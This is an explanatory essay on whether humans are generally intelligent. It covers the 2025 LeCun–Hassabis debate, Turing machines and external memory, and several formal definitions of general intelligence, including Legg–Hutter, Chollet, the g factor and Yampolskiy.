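# Are Humans Generally Intelligent, or Do They Only Approximate It with Limited Resources and External Memory?

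## The question and the ideas it rests on

General intelligence is the ability to deal with many different kinds of problem, including unfamiliar ones. People are the usual example. Researchers who want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) often describe their goal as a machine with all the mental abilities of a person, and so assume that people are generally intelligent. This is not obvious, because a person can keep only a handful of items in mind at once and calculates slowly, and much of what people achieve depends on paper, notation and methods that others worked out long before. People might be generally intelligent, or they might be specialists who get close to generality when they have enough paper and time.

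### The exchange of December 2025

Two prominent AI researchers argued about this in public at the end of 2025. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks and was then leaving Meta, said in a podcast episode released on 15 December, The Information Bottleneck's *EP20* (2025), that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". He argued that people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, and that human intelligence is specialised: "We think of ourselves as being general, but it's simply an illusion." The key passages are in The Decoder's news report *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*.

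LeCun's example was chess. A player calculating ahead has to follow a tree of possibilities, in which every move allows many replies and every reply allows many further moves. People can explore little of that tree because they lack the speed and memory that computers have. LeCun also brought up Moravec's paradox, the observation that computers had mastered calculus and other supposedly advanced skills decades earlier, while robots still struggled with things any cat can do.

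Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind and a winner of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, replied on X on 22 December that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". Universal intelligence is the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's term for the ability to act well across every environment that a computer could in principle simulate. Hassabis granted that any finite system must specialise to some degree in what it learns. But he argued that in theory, "in the Turing Machine sense", a general system can learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data, and that human brains and large AI models are both "approximate Turing Machines". As for chess, he found it more telling that people had invented the game at all, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. Elon Musk posted in agreement.

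LeCun replied on X that the disagreement was partly about vocabulary. He conceded that a properly trained human brain with an unlimited supply of pens and paper is Turing-complete, meaning that it could in principle carry out any computation. But he called it very inefficient for most problems, and so a poor performer when time and memory are limited, as in chess.

Both men also explained their positions in interviews with James Manyika of Google in the Winter/Spring 2026 issue of the journal *Dædalus*. Hassabis calls the brain "a biological approximation to a Turing machine" in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026). LeCun says in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) that human intelligence is "not general at all", because if it were, a $30 gadget could not beat its owner at chess.

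In February 2026, a group of four that included LeCun answered Hassabis more formally in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a different target for the field. They rejected the charge of confusion, distinguishing universal intelligence from general intelligence in Hassabis's sense and denying that people have either. They also called it "far from an obvious fact" that brains are even approximately Turing-complete.

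### Tasks, algorithms and machines

Most of the technical words in this exchange come from the theory of computation, and a few of them sound grander than they are.

Computer scientists describe a task as a function, a rule that pairs every permitted input with an output. For a cashier, the input is a list of prices and the output is the total. The function specifies the right answer but not how to find it. Choosing a chess move fits this description easily, since the position is the input and the move is the output. Comforting a friend fits less well because the friend reacts, but one can still treat the conversation so far as the input and the next remark as the output.

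An algorithm is a finite list of instructions for getting from the input to the output. Each instruction is simple enough to follow without judgement. In column addition, an algorithm most people learn at school, you add the digits in the rightmost column, write down the last digit of the result, carry the rest to the next column, and repeat. Counting on your fingers is a different algorithm for the same function, but it is much slower for adding up a long bill.

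A function is computable if some algorithm gives the right output for every permitted input after a finite number of steps. For example, the function that gives the day of the week for any calendar date is computable. Some well-defined functions are not computable. In the most famous example, no algorithm can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will ever finish.

A task is computable if a finite method for it exists, even if that method is impossible to carry out in practice. The board game Go has about 10^170 possible positions, according to Hassabis in the interview with Manyika. Perfect play is still computable, because an algorithm could follow every line of play to its end and pick the best, but no physical device could finish the job. The phrase "anything computable" therefore includes an enormous number of tasks that nothing in the universe will ever complete.

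The Turing machine, which the mathematician Alan Turing described in 1936, is an idealised device for running algorithms. It has an unlimited tape divided into squares, a head that reads and writes one square at a time, and a finite number of internal states. For each combination of current state and symbol under the head, a fixed table gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the state to enter next.

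A car's mileage counter does a job that makes a good first example, adding one to a number. Put the digits of 499 on the tape, one to a square, and start the head on the rightmost digit in a state called "carry". The table needs only these lines:

- On a 9, write 0, move one square left and stay in "carry".
- On any digit from 0 to 8, write the next digit up and stop.
- On a blank square, write 1 and stop.

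The head turns the last 9 into 0, moves left, turns the other 9 into 0, moves left again, turns the 4 into 5 and stops. The tape now reads 500. The same three lines work on a number with a million digits, because the tape stores the number and the machine only has to keep track of whether it is still carrying.

Turing conjectured that for any algorithm, some machine of this kind can carry it out. He based this partly on an analysis of what a person does when calculating on paper. The claim remains a conjecture because "algorithm" is an informal idea that one cannot prove things about directly, but almost all computer scientists accept it.

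The mileage machine does only one task, whereas a universal machine can imitate any other Turing machine. Its tape starts with a description of the other machine's table, followed by that machine's input. At each step, the universal machine looks up the relevant line of the description and does what the other machine would have done. Similarly, a phone can act as a calculator, a map or a chess opponent, depending on which app its owner installs. A system is called Turing-complete if it could do what a universal machine does, given unlimited storage.

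Hassabis says only "Turing Machines", but the argument requires universal Turing machines, because approximating the mileage machine would not be evidence that a brain is general.

A Turing machine without its tape is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of possible states and no other memory. An example is a counter at the door of a concert hall, with two number wheels that can show anything from 00 to 99. It goes up by one when somebody enters and down by one when somebody leaves, and at 00 a lamp comes on to tell the caretaker to lock up. When a hundred people are inside, the wheels roll over to 00 and the lamp comes on. A third wheel only delays this error until a thousand people are inside. Any fixed number of wheels has the same problem, because there are more possible crowd sizes than states, so two crowds of different sizes must leave the counter in the same state. From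 then on, the counter cannot respond to them differently.

A doorman with a notepad solves the problem by writing a stroke whenever the wheels roll over on the way up, crossing one out whenever they roll back on the way down, and ignoring the lamp while any strokes remain. The notepad is external memory, meaning storage outside the brain or processor that somebody can write to, keep and read again. A shopping list is a more familiar example. The tape of a Turing machine is external memory for the machine's few internal states.

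Strictly speaking, every laptop is a finite automaton too, because its memory is limited, though it has an enormous number of possible states. Engineers still treat it as a universal machine, and it behaves like one until the memory runs out. Hassabis presumably says "approximate" to account for this difference.

External memory also explains an apparent conflict between two statements on LeCun's side. In a reply on X, LeCun readily accepted that a trained brain with unlimited paper is Turing-complete. Two months later, Goldfeder and colleagues, including LeCun, said it was far from obvious that brains alone are.

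### Running, learning and performing

Suppose someone who has never heard of chess follows the printed code of a strong chess program line by line, using a warehouse full of paper to record the intermediate steps. They will eventually write down an excellent move. It would be odd to say that they had learned chess, and even odder to say that they played it well, since the move could take decades.

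People often use the word "general" for three abilities that the story helps distinguish. The first is running any procedure, which means carrying out any step-by-step method one receives, given enough time and storage. The person in the warehouse does this, as does any universal machine. The second is learning any task, which means being able to find and acquire a method from experience or instruction. A new laptop can run any program that fits in its memory, but it lacks this second ability because somebody has to write the program first. The third is performing any task well, which means getting good results within realistic limits of time, memory and effort. LeCun's $30 gadget performs only one task well, and it can't learn or be given a different procedure to run.

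On running any procedure, LeCun and Hassabis are close. Hassabis asserts it of the brain, approximately. LeCun grants it to the brain with paper, and Goldfeder and colleagues, who doubt it of the brain, are willing to concede it for the sake of argument because they think that it misses the point. Under real limits of memory, time and attention, they say, people can handle only a tiny sliver of possible problems. (LeCun has a calculation about the number of possible functions that is meant to show how tiny.)

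Neither of them thinks that people can perform every task well. Both appeal to the No Free Lunch theorem, the result that all learning methods do equally well on average when every possible problem counts equally. In Hassabis and Manyika, Hassabis says that no practical system can be at its best on every task at once. In the post on X, he acknowledged that even Magnus Carlsen, by many accounts the greatest chess player ever, may fall short of optimal play because he has finite memory and limited time for each move. Goldfeder and colleagues argue more harshly that Carlsen is good at chess only compared with other people, who are bad at it.

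The remaining ability, learning any task, is the one Hassabis is defending. In the interview, Hassabis infers it directly from the claim that the brain approximates a Turing machine, "meaning that, in theory, it could learn anything that is computable". The factory-fresh laptop suggests that this step needs its own argument. One possible argument is that a learning method is itself an algorithm, so a universal machine can run it, but then much depends on which learning methods a brain actually has. In the same answer, Hassabis also changes "anything" to "almost anything" and adds that people can build tools and machines to help them gain knowledge, so the learner may be a person with equipment rather than a brain alone.

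LeCun's side denies that people can learn every task, but the denial depends on how well they must perform. Goldfeder and colleagues agree that people are excellent at picking up the kinds of task that mattered in human evolution, but write that people are incapable of adapting to many tasks outside that range "at a high level". In LeCun and Manyika, LeCun similarly claims that any learning system can learn only a small number of tasks *efficiently*. Hassabis is talking about what a brain could learn with as much time, memory and data as it needs, while LeCun is talking about what it can learn to do well with the amounts it has, so a person could accept both claims without contradiction.

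The paper sorts definitions of AGI along two axes, which follow part of this division. One separates AI that can *learn* to do tasks from AI that can *do* them out of the box. The other covers which tasks count, from anything down to the important things that people can do. Neither axis has a separate place for running a procedure that somebody else supplies, although the talk of Turing machines most directly concerns that ability.

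Some of the disagreement is about the word "general," as LeCun acknowledges. He told Manyika that machines will certainly match human intelligence in every domain at some point, and a little later said, "So it's the word general that I just don't agree with."

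## What "general intelligence" can mean

LeCun objects to the word "general", but researchers use it in several senses, and a person can be general in one sense and not in another. Four of these senses have fairly exact but abstract definitions, so it helps to apply each to the same five cases: an infant, Magnus Carlsen, a chess engine, an echolocating bat, and a computer with no program.

### Universal intelligence

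Hassabis accused LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. The second term comes from *Universal Intelligence* (2007), in which Legg and Hutter summarized what many existing definitions have in common in one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then turned the sentence into a formula.

The agent is whatever acts, and the environment is whatever it acts on. At each step, the environment sends an observation and a reward, a number between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, someone repeatedly tosses two coins, and a player guesses how many will land heads and wins the coins after each correct guess. The guesses are the actions, the fallen coins are the observations and the winnings are the rewards. If the coins are fair, the player should always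 guess one head, which is right half the time. If they are biased, an intelligent player will eventually notice and change the guess. Rewards replace instructions because a cat or a simple program couldn't understand an explanation of its goal.

The score of an agent is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent.
- μ is one environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. An environment may involve chance, as the coin game does, provided that a program can work out the odds.
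- V(μ, π) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a description of it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print zeros in a loop. A trillion random digits almost always have high complexity, since there is no much shorter way to produce them than to list them.
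- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Υ is the total, which Legg and Hutter call the agent's universal intelligence.

If one environment has a complexity of 5 bits and another has 15, their weights are 1/32 and 1/32,768. An agent that fails completely in the simpler one would need perfect results in 1,024 environments as complex as the other to make up for it. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) counts this as a fault. The score depends almost entirely on the few environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, although almost all environments are more complex than that.

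Some weighting is unavoidable, because infinitely many environments can't all have the same weight in a finite total. Legg and Hutter chose weights that reward agents for using Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10, although Legg and Hutter give a more complicated rule that fits the same four numbers and continues with 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for the weights. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) points out that adding up results also assumes that success in one environment is comparable with success in another.

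Nobody can calculate the score exactly. To find K for an environment, one would have to run all the short programs and pick the shortest that produces the right description. However long one waits, some programs will still be running, and there is no general way to tell whether they will ever finish, so a shorter program than the best one so far might still turn up. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) gives this as one of the measure's two major limitations, and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) calls the measure a theoretical definition, unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. Legg and Hutter say much the same, and suggest testing agents on a sample of environments and replacing K with a computable measure that also counts how long a program runs.

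A harder problem is that the length of a program depends on the language. In a programming language with a one-word command for "chess", chess is a very simple environment. Legg and Hutter therefore have to choose a reference machine, the universal machine on which the programs run. They point out that changing the machine changes K by at most the length of a program that translates from one machine to the other. This length is a constant, which they say is small for reasonable machines. But an environment's weight depends exponentially on K, so a constant of only 20 bits can change the weight by a factor of about a million.

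Eight years later, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* how heavily the score can depend on the choice of reference machine. For an arbitrary computable behaviour, they built an environment that rewards the agent normally as long as it behaves that way, and never rewards it again once it deviates. If the reference machine gives this environment an enormous weight, the arbitrary behaviour scores almost the maximum. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter designed to have the highest possible score, can score close to the minimum if the machine used for scoring differs from the one used in its design. Leike and Hutter conclude that the score is "entirely subjective". Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, describes a similar result, in which one picks the reference machine to suit any single environment.

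These reference machines are contrived, and Legg and Hutter expected that switching between simple ones would have little effect on the scores of highly intelligent agents. But neither they nor Leike and Hutter found a rule for choosing the right machine. The measure is probably reliable when the agents being compared differ greatly in intelligence, and unreliable when they are close.

Legg and Hutter give a very low score to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, because chess is one environment with a small weight and Deep Blue does nothing useful in the others. They rank it below a crude program that keeps a table of what it saw, what it did and what reward followed, and usually repeats whatever worked best. They reach no verdict on humans. They write that people should do well in extremely simple environments, but that much of the brain is specialised for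 handling information from the human senses, and that people might not score much higher than some learning algorithms.

The forum post *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* is more pessimistic. It argues that people would score very low because they would be hopeless at predicting what a randomly chosen, complicated Turing machine will do. One commenter replied that nothing with limited computing power could predict that. The reply is fair, but it only shows that anything else with limited computing power would do badly too. Complicated machines also may not affect the score much, since simple environments have nearly all the weight.

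Legg and Hutter deliberately ignore how much computation an agent uses. A machine that looked up every response in an impossibly large table would score the same as a clever one that behaved identically. Universal intelligence therefore measures how well an agent performs tasks, but without the realistic limits on time and memory that LeCun insists on. It does account for learning, since an agent that learns slowly from its observations collects less reward.

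The measure is still used as an ideal. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report co-written by Legg and Hutter, places machine intelligence on a continuum, with human-level AGI some way along it and universal AI at the far end.

### Human-scope generality

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, thought a single absolute scale of intelligence was a mistake. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks, given its initial knowledge, its amount of experience and how different the new tasks are from the old ones. Skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can raise it to any level by building in knowledge or supplying more training data.

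Chollet arranges systems on a scale according to how much novelty they can handle:

- A program that plays noughts and crosses by checking every possibility does not generalise at all, because nothing it meets is new.
- Local generalisation means handling new examples of a familiar task. A program that has learned to tell cats from dogs in thousands of photographs can do this with a photograph it has not seen before.
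- Broad generalisation means coping with unforeseen situations across a whole category of related tasks. Chollet's examples are a fully self-driving car and a robot that can walk into a strange kitchen and make coffee.
- Extreme generalisation means handling entirely new tasks that have only abstract features in common with anything the system has met before.

Chollet uses "generality" to mean extreme generalisation across the range of human experience, though "human-scope generality" is a clearer name. He admits that it is "only 'general' in a limited sense", and reserves "universality" for the ability to handle any task that anyone could practically tackle in our universe. Even universality is narrower than the "every possible problem" of the No Free Lunch theorem, because our universe has particular laws and many conceivable problems never come up in it.

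For Chollet, general intelligence is a matter of degree and depends on a reference point. To assess a system, one has to specify a range of tasks, how efficiently the system turns knowledge and experience into skill within that range, and how hard it is to generalise to those tasks. Chollet recommends the human range because it is the only one people can currently assess meaningfully, and expects that machines might one day generalise better than people within it or cover a wider one.

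A program may handle a situation it has never met because its developer anticipated it and programmed the response. Chollet therefore prefers to ask about situations that are new to both the system and its developer. People do well by this standard if evolution counts as the developer, because they handle situations that no earlier humans faced.

Chollet's formal definition shares some of the problems of Legg and Hutter's. It expresses the difficulty of generalising to a task as a fraction. The denominator is the length of the shortest program that solves the task, and the numerator is the length of the shortest program that produces this solution from the best solution to the training examples. If training provides nearly everything needed, the fraction is close to 0. In *On a measure of intelligence*, the logician Yuri Gurevich (2024) supposes that the two lengths are 1 and 100 bits, so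 the difficulty is 1/100. In a language that makes every such program a million bits longer, the fraction becomes 1,000,001/1,000,100, which is almost 1, so a task that was rated very easy is now rated very hard. The lengths are also uncomputable. Gurevich doesn't think this hurts Chollet's approach much, because the approach doesn't really depend on the formula. But it does mean that human-scope generality is defined no more exactly than universal intelligence, although it is easier to test with puzzles.

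### The g factor

Psychologists used the phrase "general intelligence" long before AI researchers did, and they meant something else by it. In the early twentieth century, the British psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that scores on different mental tests were positively correlated, even when the tests seemed to have little to do with each other. People who do better than average on a vocabulary test, for example, also tend to do better than average on mental arithmetic and puzzles with shapes. Gurevich reports that Richard Haier, editor of the journal *Intelligence*, calls this "the most replicated finding in all of psychology".

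A statistical method called factor analysis then gives each person a single number that accounts for as much of the shared pattern as possible. This number, called the g factor or g, correlates more strongly with some tests than with others. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) describes the model behind nearly all major IQ tests as a hierarchy, with g at the top, broad abilities such as memory and processing speed below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the base.

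The g factor describes only differences between people. If a test asked adults to recognise their own mothers, nearly everyone would get full marks, so the scores would hardly vary and the test would have no effect on g. The same would happen with a test that everyone failed, such as catching moths in the dark by listening for echoes. Because g leaves out what everyone can do and what no one can do, it cannot show how wide the range of human abilities is. Chollet notes that test writers leave out impossible tasks anyway, since including them would be pointless. IQ scores are also relative. Psychologists set the average at 100, and it would still be 100 if everyone became twice as clever.

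The psychologist Steven Pinker compares g to horsepower, which is a meaningful quantity but doesn't explain how a car moves. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* calls the name "general intelligence" a misnomer, because g reflects a correlation among several human abilities, not intelligence in every domain.

Chollet compares intelligence to physical fitness. If people ran, swam, did sit-ups and threw basketballs, their results would probably correlate, and one could extract a physical g factor that matched the everyday idea of being fit. That would not mean a very fit person could handle any physical task. The human body can't survive on the surface of Venus or in most of the universe. Yet bodies that evolved for running in the East African savanna can also climb Mount Everest and swim across lakes. Chollet thinks the mind, too, is surprisingly adaptable given its origins but highly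 specialised relative to the full range of conceivable tasks. The analogy explains well why a general factor is no evidence of unlimited range, but it can't establish how far the mind's range extends.

### Learning whatever any other agent can learn

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy gives the strictest definition in *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence* (2021), where an agent is general "if it can learn anything another agent can learn". By this definition, humans are not general if some agent can learn a task that no human can learn. Yampolskiy says that such tasks exist and that computer programs already do some of them. He concludes that humans are not general, and that "human-level AI" and "AGI" are therefore different things. AGI in this sense is already superintelligence, because it can learn everything that every narrower system can.

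Yampolskiy describes dolphins, elephants, mice and people as general within different but overlapping sets of tasks. Humans can do many things that other animals can't learn, but the human set doesn't include everything other animals can do. Yampolskiy and Chollet, whom he quotes at length, both believe that people are adaptable within a limited range. They differ mainly over whether to call that general.

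The argument is valid, so whether to accept its conclusion depends on the definition. Oddly, that definition makes an agent's generality depend on which other agents exist. If engineers build a machine tomorrow that can learn something no existing agent can, a person who is general today could stop being general without changing in any way.

A worse problem is that no computer program could meet the definition. For any program that tries to predict the next digit in a sequence of 0s and 1s, we can make a sequence by running the program at each step and writing down the opposite of its prediction. The program gets every digit wrong, but a second program that contains the rule for making the sequence gets every digit right, so the second can master something the first can't. The same construction works against any predictor, including one that combines all the methods its designers could think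 of. Requiring AGI to cover only what is efficiently learnable, as Yampolskiy does at one point, helps little, because if the first program is fast, the second is too. Read strictly, the definition excludes every possible machine as well as people, so failing to meet it is not a limitation specific to people.

### The five cases

The first column's verdict on the chess engine comes from Legg and Hutter, who leave the verdict on humans open. Most of the other entries in the table are inferences from the definitions.

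| | Universal intelligence | Human-scope generality | g factor | Yampolskiy's strict notion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infant | Unknown; poor where rewards come early | High, as a learner | Only relative to other infants | Not general |
| Magnus Carlsen | Unknown; chess adds very little | High | Only relative to other people | Not general |
| Chess engine | Very low | Local at most | Does not apply | Not general |
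| Echolocating bat | Unknown; probably above the chess engine | Low | Does not apply on human tests | General only within a limited set of tasks |
| Computer with no program | About as low as possible | None | Does not apply | Not general |

An infant's intelligence is hard to judge because an infant can do very little but can learn a great deal. Legg and Hutter discuss whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult and decide that the answer depends on the time allowed. Experience alone may be enough to solve a problem immediately, and trying vast numbers of answers may be enough to solve it eventually, so they settle on the ability to learn and adapt quickly. In their formula, however, each environment determines when rewards are given, and an infant would miss the early ones. Chollet's definition suits infants much better because it separates the ability to acquire skills from the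 skills themselves.

A chess engine plays better than Carlsen, but nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it. Chollet takes this as evidence that the person could have learned many other things. We can't infer the same about an engine whose developers built the skill in. Legg and Hutter similarly argue that Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules of chess changed, whereas Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers reworked it. Carlsen's chess rating doesn't reveal his g score, though, because that would require him to take intelligence tests.

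Goldfeder and colleagues give echolocation as an example of something that many animals do well and people can't do at a high level. It counts against people under Yampolskiy's definition if they really can't learn it. It hardly matters under the Legg–Hutter measure, because the agent receives its observations as symbols, so good ears are no advantage. A bat's ability to notice which actions bring food would help its score, and is probably enough to put it ahead of Deep Blue.

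A computer with no program is at or near the bottom of every column in the table. It takes no actions, so it gets a reward only where the environment gives one whatever the computer does, and it can't learn because nobody has given it a learning method. Yampolskiy quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec's remark that computers are "universal machines" whose potential extends over "a boundless expanse of tasks". This is true of running procedures, but none of the four notions measures the ability to run any procedure, so proving that a brain is Turing-complete would not by itself change any entry in the table.

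### Is the word empty?

Some critics think that defining "general intelligence" more carefully is a waste of effort. Pinker, in a letter that first appeared on the blog Shtetl-Optimized, calls the concept "meaningless". He thinks most descriptions of AGI are either circular or mystical. "Smarter than humans in every way" is circular because it doesn't say what "smarter" means, and the power to solve any problem is mystical because it would be magic. Pinker would define intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment, and he infers that there are as many intelligences as goals and environments.

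Goldfeder and colleagues see a different kind of circular reasoning in the claim that humans are general. Some people make this claim because an educated adult can do many kinds of things, such as planning, moving about and thinking abstractly. Others make it because a person can specialise in anything from medicine to plumbing. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that both groups choose their list of tasks by looking at what humans do, then conclude that humans are the model of generality. They also consider Chollet's phrase about being general "in a limited sense" a contradiction in terms.

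The charge of circularity doesn't apply to universal intelligence, because its definition doesn't mention people. In 2007, Legg and Hutter came close to setting out what general intelligence would consist of, though Pinker later wrote that no logician had ever done so. Their one-sentence definition is nearly the same as Pinker's, except that it covers a wide range of environments rather than one. If there are as many intelligences as environments, their formula is one way to add them up. The charge of mysticism does apply to Yampolskiy's definition, because no program could satisfy it.

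The objection to human-scope generality is stronger, but it proves less than Goldfeder and colleagues suppose. Calling people general because they can do what they already do would be circular. But the claim that the same brain can learn to fly a plane, play the piano or solve equations, none of which existed while that brain was evolving, could easily have been false, so it is not circular. "General in a limited sense" is also not a contradiction in ordinary English. A general practitioner, for example, treats a wide range of illnesses but sends some patients to a surgeon.

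The AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend the concept in *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They concede that people are not universal and that there is no mature formal theory of generality, but they think it can still make sense to compare how general two things are. Deep Blue could play chess but not even draughts. The methods behind AlphaGo, the program that mastered Go, were more general because they also produced excellent chess and good results on Atari video games, though they still couldn't fetch milk from the shop. Yudkowsky and Soares advise judging generality by how much something can learn rather than how much it knows. In their comparison, a driver who has studied a map of the town can get anywhere, while one who has memorised the routes to work and to the shops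 may be quicker on those routes.

The word "general" can be meaningful without a theory of intelligence, just as people used "hotter" and "colder" sensibly long before anyone had a theory of heat. Comparing two systems is easiest when one can learn everything the other can and more, as with AlphaGo's methods and Deep Blue. It is harder when each can learn something the other can't. Humans can learn far more of the tasks a person would list than bats can, but a list based on what bats need to do would start with catching moths in the dark. To say which is more general overall, one has to decide how much each task counts. Legg and Hutter give the most weight to simple environments and Chollet counts the tasks that matter to people, while Yudkowsky and Soares say they have no way of measuring overall generality.

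Yudkowsky and Soares's favourite evidence also involves more than brains. A peregrine falcon can dive at 240 miles an hour and a sperm whale can go miles below the surface of the sea. People have gone faster and deeper inside metal machines, which Yudkowsky and Soares credit to "the sheer versatility of our minds". But the engineers who designed those machines relied on drawings, calculations on paper and several centuries of other people's physics, not on memory alone.

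## A person with pencil and paper as a universal computer

In 1936, a computer was a person who did long calculations on paper by fixed rules, and many thousands of them worked in business, government and research, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997). Turing (1936) modelled the Turing machine on these workers in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*. Hassabis calls the brain an approximation to a Turing machine, but Turing originally designed the machine to imitate a person.

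*Entscheidungsproblem* is German for "decision problem". Logicians wanted a method that would decide, for any formula in a certain logical language, whether it was provable. Turing showed that no such method exists. To rule out every possible method, he first had to define what a method is, which he did by asking what a person can do while following one.

### Turing's clerk

Since "computer" has changed its meaning, it is easier to call the person a clerk. Turing's analysis comes late in the paper, which Copeland (2004) reprints in *The Essential Turing* with a long guide for newcomers.

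The clerk writes on squared paper, with one symbol to a square. Turing replaces the page with a single long strip, which becomes the machine's tape, because a second dimension is convenient for sums in columns but never essential. His former student Robin Gandy thought Turing had argued this point much too briefly. It is easy to defend for ordinary squared paper, though, because one can copy the rows of a page onto a strip one after another and mark where each row ends.

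The clerk uses a finite set of symbols, which becomes the machine's alphabet. If there were infinitely many, some would differ by only a speck of ink and the clerk would mix them up. This limit hardly restricts what the clerk can write, because a row of symbols can replace a new one, as 1 and 7 do in 17.

The clerk's field of view is also limited. Nobody can tell at a glance whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number. Turing imagines a mathematics paper so long that it refers back to Theorem 157767733443477. To find that theorem, a reader would have to compare the numbers figure by figure, perhaps ticking off the figures in pencil. Turing therefore assumes that the clerk sees at most a fixed number of squares at once and can shift attention only a fixed distance at a time. The machine's head corresponds to the clerk's eye. The standard head reads one square and moves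 one square at a time, but it can do the work of a wider head by reading several squares in turn.

Turing next assumes that only finitely many states of mind matter to the calculation. His reason is that "the human memory is necessarily limited", and he adds that a clerk can always avoid a more complicated state of mind by writing more down. States of mind become the machine's internal states, which Copeland pictures as the positions of a dial.

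A dial can stand in for the clerk's mind because, for each state of mind, one can list what the clerk does on seeing each possible arrangement of symbols. With finitely many states and arrangements, the complete list is finite, however rich the clerk's inner life may be.

Lastly, Turing breaks the work into steps so simple that it is hard to imagine dividing them further. In each step, the clerk either changes one symbol or looks at a different square, and may also change state of mind. The clerk's current state of mind and the symbols in view determine the next step. These steps become the lines of the machine's rule table.

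### Adding one to eleven

Suppose a clerk has a strip with the binary number 1011 (8 + 2 + 1, or eleven), a card with six rules, and a slip of paper marked SEEK. The clerk starts at the leftmost digit.

| Slip says | Square shows | Write | Move | New slip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEEK | 0 | 0 | right | SEEK |
| SEEK | 1 | 1 | right | SEEK |
| SEEK | blank | blank | left | CARRY |
| CARRY | 1 | 0 | left | CARRY |
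| CARRY | 0 | 1 | left | STOP |
| CARRY | blank | 1 | left | STOP |

The clerk finds the line that matches the slip and the square, carries out its instructions, and repeats. Each line combines writing with moving, as Turing's tables often do.

| Step | Slip | Square and symbol | Action | Strip afterwards | New slip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | SEEK | 1st, 1 | keep the 1, go right | 1011 | SEEK |
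| 2 | SEEK | 2nd, 0 | keep the 0, go right | 1011 | SEEK |
| 3 | SEEK | 3rd, 1 | keep the 1, go right | 1011 | SEEK |
| 4 | SEEK | 4th, 1 | keep the 1, go right | 1011 | SEEK |
| 5 | SEEK | 5th, blank | keep it blank, go left | 1011 | CARRY |
| 6 | CARRY | 4th, 1 | write 0, go left | 1010 | CARRY |
| 7 | CARRY | 3rd, 1 | write 0, go left | 1000 | CARRY |
| 8 | CARRY | 2nd, 0 | write 1, go left | 1100 | STOP |

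The strip now reads 1100, which is twelve.

The slip comes from a second version of Turing's argument, meant for readers who were uneasy about states of mind. He imagines a clerk who does only one step at a sitting, then leaves and forgets it. Before leaving, the clerk writes a note on how to continue. Since the note and the strip contain everything the next step requires, eight different clerks could do this sum on eight different days. None of them would need to know binary, or even that they were adding.

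The logician Kurt Gödel greatly admired Turing's definition of a mechanical procedure but objected to the assumption that states of mind are finite in number. He thought their number might grow without limit, because the mind "is not static, but constantly developing". This is plausible for a mathematician over a career, but it doesn't change what the clerks do. To follow the card, a clerk who becomes wiser on day six must still write 0 where the card requires it. Gödel's point matters more for how people devise the instructions on the cards.

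In *Putting neurons in culture*, a set of lecture slides, the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene argues that a Turing machine is a bad description of how people recognise a face or a word, which involves many processes running at once. He thinks it may be a good description of slow, conscious thought, which takes one step at a time. In an experiment by Jérôme Sackur and Dehaene, people saw a digit too briefly to be aware of it. They could still do better than chance at naming it, adding two to it, or judging whether it was larger or smaller than a fixed number, but they were only guessing when they had to add two and then compare the result. People seem to be able to perform single operations without awareness, but not to chain them together. If so, only a small part of the mind can imitate a Turing machine.

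### The paper machine

Turing's analysis shows that a machine can do whatever the clerk can do. To call a person universal, one needs the reverse, that the clerk can do whatever any Turing machine can do. This is easier to show, because a machine's rule table is a list of simple instructions that a person can follow without insight. The logician Alonzo Church made the point in a 1937 review of Turing's paper. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing* quotes his remark that a human calculator with pencil, paper and explicit instructions "can be regarded as a kind of Turing machine".

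A person with pencil and paper is a universal computer almost by definition, because logicians of the 1930s counted a method as mechanical only if a person could, in principle, carry it out with nothing but those tools. We therefore learn little about people from the fact that they can follow every such method. The surprise was that a machine with a short rule table could follow them all too.

The clerk who adds one is following a single card, but could follow a different card tomorrow. Such a person works as a universal machine, and the card describes the machine to imitate. In *Intelligent Machinery*, a 1948 report for the National Physical Laboratory in London, Turing called a person working from written rules a "paper machine" and claimed that anyone with paper, a pencil and a rubber, under strict discipline, is in effect a universal machine.

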